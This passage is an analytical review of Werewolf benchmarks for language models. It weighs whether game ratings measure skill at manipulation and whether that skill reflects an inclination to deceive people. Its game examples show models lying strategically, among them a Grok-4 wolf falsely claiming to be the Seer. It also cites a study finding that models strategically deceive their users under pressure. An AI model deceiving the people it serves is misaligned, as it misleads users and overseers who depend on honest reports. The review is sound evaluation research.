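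According to Foaster, smaller open models mostly stay at levels 0 and 1, while Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2 occasionally reach levels 3 or 4 in elections. Foaster also places Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 at levels 3 and 4, but finds OpenAI's o4-mini rigid despite its training in step-by-step reasoning. It says GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano copy the form of GPT-5's play but lack the depth to sustain it.

Foaster doesn't report how often each model played at each level or how that changed with model size, which it would need to do to support a claim that play improves in steps. It also gives no rule for assigning a game to a level. Some of the observations come from earlier tests that didn't contribute to the ratings. The sizes of the closed models are unknown, and Foaster infers that they are large partly from how well they play, which makes the argument circular. Sorting play into a few levels can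 also make gradual improvement look like a series of jumps.

He and colleagues provide some of the missing data by testing several sizes of model from the same families. In the Gemma3 family, villagers' accuracy rises from 36 per cent at 4 billion parameters to 59 per cent at 12 billion, then only to 65 per cent at 27 billion, which could be a sudden improvement. In the Qwen3 family, it rises from 16 per cent at 1.7 billion to 37 per cent at 4 billion and 63 per cent at 32 billion, which could equally be a gradual one. Three sizes per family are too few to tell, and voting well as a villager is a different skill from running for mayor or planning a kill.

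### How reliable are the profiles?

Foaster's long profiles give each model something like a personality, describing GPT-5 as a calm architect, Kimi-K2 as a showman and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a cautious follower. The quoted speeches illustrate these descriptions well, but Foaster doesn't say who read the transcripts, how many they read, or how they decided that a habit was typical. It calls its four showcase plays representative but doesn't say how often such plays occurred.

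The wording of the model profiles is another reason for caution. Grok-4 and GPT-5-mini have identical one-sentence summaries of their play as wolves, and much of the analysis below is nearly identical too. Both profiles describe a model "prioritizing social dominance and narrative control over subtle deception" and end with the same image of a howling pack. This suggests that someone reused a description, though the two models may also play alike. An analysis in the Grok-4-fast-reasoning profile switches from English to French mid-sentence, so the editing was evidently light.

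Kimi-K2's profile cites Hugo's slip and false Witch claim twice, first presenting the claim as a signature tactic that turned an error into an advantage, then as a desperate attempt to recover from a weakness. Either reading is defensible, so a written coding rule and a second reader would help.

He and colleagues ran such checks when they counted broken promises in two other games. They compared labels from two language models and a fixed set of sentence patterns, and all three gave rates of promise-keeping within two percentage points of each other. They also checked by hand 40 of the labels that the sentence patterns had missed, and confirmed 34.

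## What the results say about persuasion and deception

In its tournament report, *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, Foaster treats the wolf rating as a measure of manipulation and the villager rating as a measure of resistance to it, with its future "digital coworkers" in mind. The Decoder adopted this interpretation, writing that GPT-5 had won "by mastering manipulation and strategic thinking", and saw the results as further evidence that models are becoming capable social actors.

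Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more interested in the reasoning. Blockchain.News' *AI Models Benchmark* (2025) paraphrases his 31 August post on how players must think through one another's psychology, including how others will interpret their strategy. The paraphrase doesn't name Foaster, though the date and description fit its benchmark. If the post was about that benchmark, Brockman was praising a test that an OpenAI model had just won. The site itself suggested uses such as negotiation bots and customer service agents.

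These readings assume that a model that wins as the wolves is good at manipulation and that the skill would also work on people. Some also assume that the model is inclined to use it. The games provide some evidence of skill at manipulation, but almost none that the skill would work on people or that the model is inclined to use it.

### The wolves had to lie

A wolf that tells the truth loses, so GPT-5's wolf rating measures how well it deceives when its role demands it, not how often it would deceive a user who wanted honest help.

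The rules require deception but leave the choice of lies to the model. In one game, the Seer, Eve, correctly exposed a Grok-4 wolf called Bob. Bob responded with an unscripted lie, claiming that he was the real Seer and had found Eve to be a wolf, and the only other villager left believed him. The ability to deceive also matters in its own right, because a model that lies badly can do less harm by lying. Google gives a similar reason for using Werewolf in safety research, saying that the game lets researchers probe a model's capacity for deception without real-world stakes.

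But an inventive lie told in a role that calls for lying is still evidence of skill. Lies by players on the village's side, who have less reason to lie, are better evidence of inclination. Oscar, a Witch and mayor played by Kimi-K2, let slip that the Witch had saved Katia. Katia, the Seer, then identified him as the Witch. Oscar denied it and accused her of being a wolf, but the village noticed the contradiction and voted him out. He was deceiving his own side, but Witches often have good reason to hide their role, so this looks more like a bad tactic than a general willingness to lie.

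Testing whether a model is inclined to deceive requires a setting where nobody has asked it to. *WOLF* cites one such study, by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2024), which found that language models can strategically deceive their users under pressure. Foaster's games include no such setting.

### Everyone listening was a model

The villagers GPT-5 fooled were all language models, and some of them fell for arguments that might not work on people. In one game, a wolf mayor demanded that players support their accusations with quotations and a clear chain of reasoning. The Seer, Hugo, correctly accused her but didn't follow the format, and villagers played by Gemini 2.5 Flash voted against him partly for that reason. In another game, a Grok-4 villager sided with a GPT-5 wolf against the real Seer because the wolf's "structure is helping the village". Human players might also find this behaviour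 helpful, or they might find it bossy and suspicious.

Using models as the audience suits one of Foaster's aims, which is to learn how agents will treat other agents. Claims about persuading people require evidence from human listeners. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), whom *WOLF* also cites, compared deceptive and honest explanations written by language models and found that the deceptive ones more often led people to change their beliefs about misinformation. This is direct evidence about human listeners, though it concerns explanations rather than a debate among rivals.

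The closest evidence from Werewolf comes from He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*. They ran 20 games, each with one person and seven models. The person's side won seven of the ten games in which the person was on the village side, and eight of the ten in which the person was a wolf.

Only the first ten games involved models lying to a person, and the wolves won three of them. The person was one voter among several, so those wins don't show that a model persuaded a human. The wolves may also have been weak. In one published transcript they are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, both older than GPT-5, and the human villager joined five models in voting out GPT-3.5 on the first day. The eight wins by human wolves concern instead whether people can deceive models.

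### Persuading and blending in

In the same study, He, Huang and colleagues also examined whether persuasive models do better at Werewolf. They gave models a 70-item questionnaire about situations such as negotiations and public speaking. Each answer scored close to 100 if it was assertive and close to 0 if it was accommodating. Kimi-K2 had the highest average, 94.6, and GLM 4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had the lowest, 86.0. Kimi-K2's score fits Foaster's description of it as a showman.

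The models then played 72 games each in random roles. The moderately persuasive models won between 40 and 51 per cent of their games, and the more compliant ones won between 54 and 57 per cent. The researchers conclude that compliance helps villagers cooperate and helps wolves avoid notice. However, the best moderately persuasive model won only two fewer games than the worst compliant one (37 against 39).

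They also ran six fixed line-ups of 20 games each. The paper gives accuracy figures for each role and developer, so readers can work out whose models played the wolves.

| Developers of the wolves | Wolf wins in 20 games |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1) | 2 in one line-up, 2 in another |
| Google and Alibaba | 5 |
| Anthropic and DeepSeek | 9 |
| Zhipu and ByteDance | 9 in one line-up, 4 in another |

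The researchers take the line-ups with two and nine wins as evidence that compliant models make better wolves. But the persuasive wolves with two wins were old OpenAI models, which may just have played badly. Zhipu's and ByteDance's models had the two lowest questionnaire scores, and they won only four games in their other line-up. The villagers differed and there were few games, so it is hard to separate the effect of temperament from the strength of the players.

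In Foaster's results, models with high wolf ratings differ widely in how much they openly persuade. GPT-5, the highest-rated wolf, takes charge. Grok-4-fast-reasoning, rated second, often declines to run for mayor, speaks just enough to avoid suspicion and lets the villagers make mistakes. Kimi-K2 is as outspoken as its questionnaire score suggests and still had the second-best wolf rating among the original seven models.

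### Reasoning about other minds

Some of the private reasoning supports Brockman's reading. Frank, a Witch played by Grok-4, had to decide whom to poison after the village eliminated a wolf called Eve. Oscar had helped vote her out, which seemed to clear him. Frank considered how Oscar wanted others to interpret that vote, and concluded that Oscar was a wolf who had turned on his partner to win the village's trust. Frank poisoned Oscar and won the game.

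But Frank also calls this "a common wolf tactic" in its notes. Werewolf has many familiar tricks, and a model that has read about them can recognise one without working out another player's thoughts from scratch. In a related criticism, Mittal (2026) argues in *Triadic Werewolf* that every clue in a two-sided game points towards a single hidden team, so a model that knows how such conversations usually go can score well without simulating anyone's incentives. Mittal adds a role that Foaster's game lacks, a Jester who wins by being voted out, so a player who looks guilty may be doing so on purpose.

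The private notes may not reflect what drives a move. The evidence that they do is strongest when they explain an action that would otherwise make little sense. For example, Grace, a wolf played by Qwen3, repeatedly tried to vote for herself, which the game doesn't allow. Grace wrote in her notes that appearing willing to sacrifice herself would build trust, and it's hard to see why she would keep trying without some such plan. Foaster could test the link directly by editing the notes before a move and checking whether the move changes, but it reports no such test.

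### Separating one player from the team

Song and colleagues point out that win rates can hide individual skill, since a player may make poor decisions and still win because of strong teammates. This is less of a problem for Foaster than for most Werewolf studies, because a single model plays the whole team. However, the villager rating doesn't show which roles a model plays well, because it combines the Seer's handling of secret information, the Witch's use of her potions and the ordinary villagers' judgement.

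Using one model per team also means that teammates can sound alike, a clue that has little to do with lying. Two GPT-OSS-120B wolves defended themselves in such similar terms that a villager said they had "read the same script". Some of that model's poor wolf rating may therefore come from having a copy of itself as a partner. Avoiding such echoes is part of playing a wolf well, though, and GPT-5 managed it. Sounding alike can also hurt villagers. When three of them accused a Gemini 2.5 Pro wolf with nearly the same argument, the wolf's partner called them a "suspicious bloc" and persuaded the village to eliminate one of the three, the Seer. Mixed teams would remove most of this effect.

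*WOLF* tries to measure individual players more directly by judging each statement. After a player speaks, that player records whether the statement was deceptive, and the others record how suspicious they found it. In principle, this separates lying from detecting lies much better than Foaster's team results do.

The deception labels are unreliable. According to the abstract, wolves deceived in 31 per cent of turns, but in one table they marked 56 of 74 statements (76 per cent) as deceptive. Villagers marked 71 per cent of their own statements as deceptive, apparently because they counted hedging and omissions. The table also covers only 324 statements, which would fill ten games of the reported average length, although the paper describes 100 games.

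With those labels, listeners did only slightly better than chance. Given one deceptive and one honest statement, they would find the deceptive one more suspicious about 55 to 58 per cent of the time. Suspicion of wolves rose from about 52 to 62 per cent over a game, while suspicion of ordinary villagers stayed flat. This somewhat supports Foaster's view that a false story becomes harder to maintain as evidence builds up. But *WOLF* doesn't name the models it tested, so its results can't confirm or challenge GPT-5's lead.

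### Comparing models with skilled people

Song and colleagues object more broadly to judging models by games played only among models. They argue that such games produce formulaic speech and anecdotal failures, like that of the Foaster Witch who believed a wolf's false story. They propose comparing models with good human players instead.

They collected more than 100 hours of *Panda Kill*, a televised Werewolf show, covering over 80 games and 48 players. Annotators picked out decisive moments involving the most valuable player on the winning side. The model is given only what was public at that moment and chooses from nine actions, one of which reflects what that player did. Random guessing would score 11 per cent. The questions cover five skills, including spotting or carrying out deception and choosing a persuasive statement. In two further tests, the model chooses whom to vote for and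 identifies who is on the other side.

The table gives the scores of the four models that also appear on Foaster's first board.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five speech skills | 72% | 60% | 58% | 49% |
| Deception | 70% | 53% | 56% | 43% |
| Persuasive statements | 88% | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Same vote as the human player | 73% | 62% | 49% | 55% |
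| Identifying opponents | 56% | 62% | 51% | 58% |

GPT-5 comes well behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on the speech tests and slightly behind Flash on deception. This weakens the idea that GPT-5 was the best model of its time at every part of social deception. But the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the questions and the wrong answers, which may have made the test easier for that model. Gemini 2.5 Pro loses first place on the two tests that don't depend on those answers, where DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp matches the human votes most often and GPT-5 is best at identifying opponents.

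The scoring also assumes that the human player's choice was right, so a model could get no credit for an equally good move. Choosing a persuasive line from a list is easier than maintaining a lie through three rounds of questions. Foaster tests whether models can maintain the lie, so both results can be true.

In one experiment that bears directly on persuasion, Song and colleagues rewrote the players' speeches as neutral summaries, keeping the public evidence the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the voting and identification tests rose from about 50 to 53 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by less than one point. This fits Foaster's description of Flash as easily persuaded by a good story and GPT-5 as harder to persuade, but Flash's gain is small enough to be noise.

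### Different rules and newer models

Foaster's rules may have suited GPT-5 especially well. According to Foaster, GPT-5's wolves always run for mayor and almost always win the post, which carries a casting vote, usually by promising order and accountability. Fixed speaking rounds also suit a player that sets agendas, and the unpublished prompts may have encouraged this style.

Winning the mayoral election itself takes persuasion, since the wolves need villagers' votes. GPT-5 also ranked first when playing the villagers, where it had no partner to help it get elected. Repeating the games without a mayor would show how much of its lead depends on having that office in the game.

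Google's Game Arena provides a large comparison without one. Its Werewolf games have eight players: two wolves, a Seer, a Doctor who can protect someone each night, and four ordinary villagers. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues first tested how much the rules mattered by putting Gemini 3 Pro in every seat and playing 500 games under each of four sets of rules. The village won 73 per cent of games under the standard rules, which let the Seer reveal itself at once and rely on the Doctor's protection every night.

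The researchers then stopped the Doctor from protecting itself or the same player twice in a row, made tied votes eliminate nobody, and rotated the order of speaking and voting. The village's win rate fell to 57 per cent. If rule changes can change results this much when the same model plays every role, Foaster's ratings could also depend heavily on its rules.

Eight models played 31,472 games in the main competition. To rate them, the researchers imagine a contest in which two players each pick a model and a third picks the role that best separates the two. A model's rating is its average win-rate advantage across the opponents and roles that come up when all three choose well. Strong opponents come up often, so a rating near zero is very good. The researchers also calculated ordinary Elo ratings, with the weakest model set to zero.

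| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10% | −0.01 to 0.21% | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.36% | −0.67 to −0.05% | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | −1.72 to −0.52% | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | −1.98 to −0.64% | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | −4.33 to −3.01% | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | −6.05 to −4.41% | 50 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | −6.17 to −4.39% | 39 |
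| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | −7.93 to −5.63% | 0 |

OpenAI no longer led in Google's contest. The two Gemini models held the top places when it launched in February 2026 and still held them in the September paper. GPT-5 didn't take part, so the results don't overturn its win over the models of mid-2025. Only Grok 4 and GPT-5 mini appear on both leaderboards, and Grok 4 ranks higher on each.

The role estimates support one of Foaster's broader patterns, in which the top two models did well as both wolves and villagers and the weakest did badly in every role. They also show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning hurt their teams when they played the Seer, which a single villager rating is too coarse to capture. This may be because they shared what they knew in ways that drew suspicion.

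Across all the games, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no rock-paper-scissors pattern, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But random samples of 1,000 games contained about two such loops on average. This is a further reason to doubt the pattern Foaster saw in its much smaller tournament.

They also found that voting measures barely distinguished the models, because players tended to vote for the same target whatever they privately believed. If the same happens in Foaster's games, players may vote against a villager because they are following the group, even when no wolf has convinced them.

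Skill at Werewolf didn't carry over to poker, which also involves hidden information and bluffing, though the models played it without talking. GPT-5.2 won the most at poker, while Gemini 3 Pro, the best Werewolf player, lost money.
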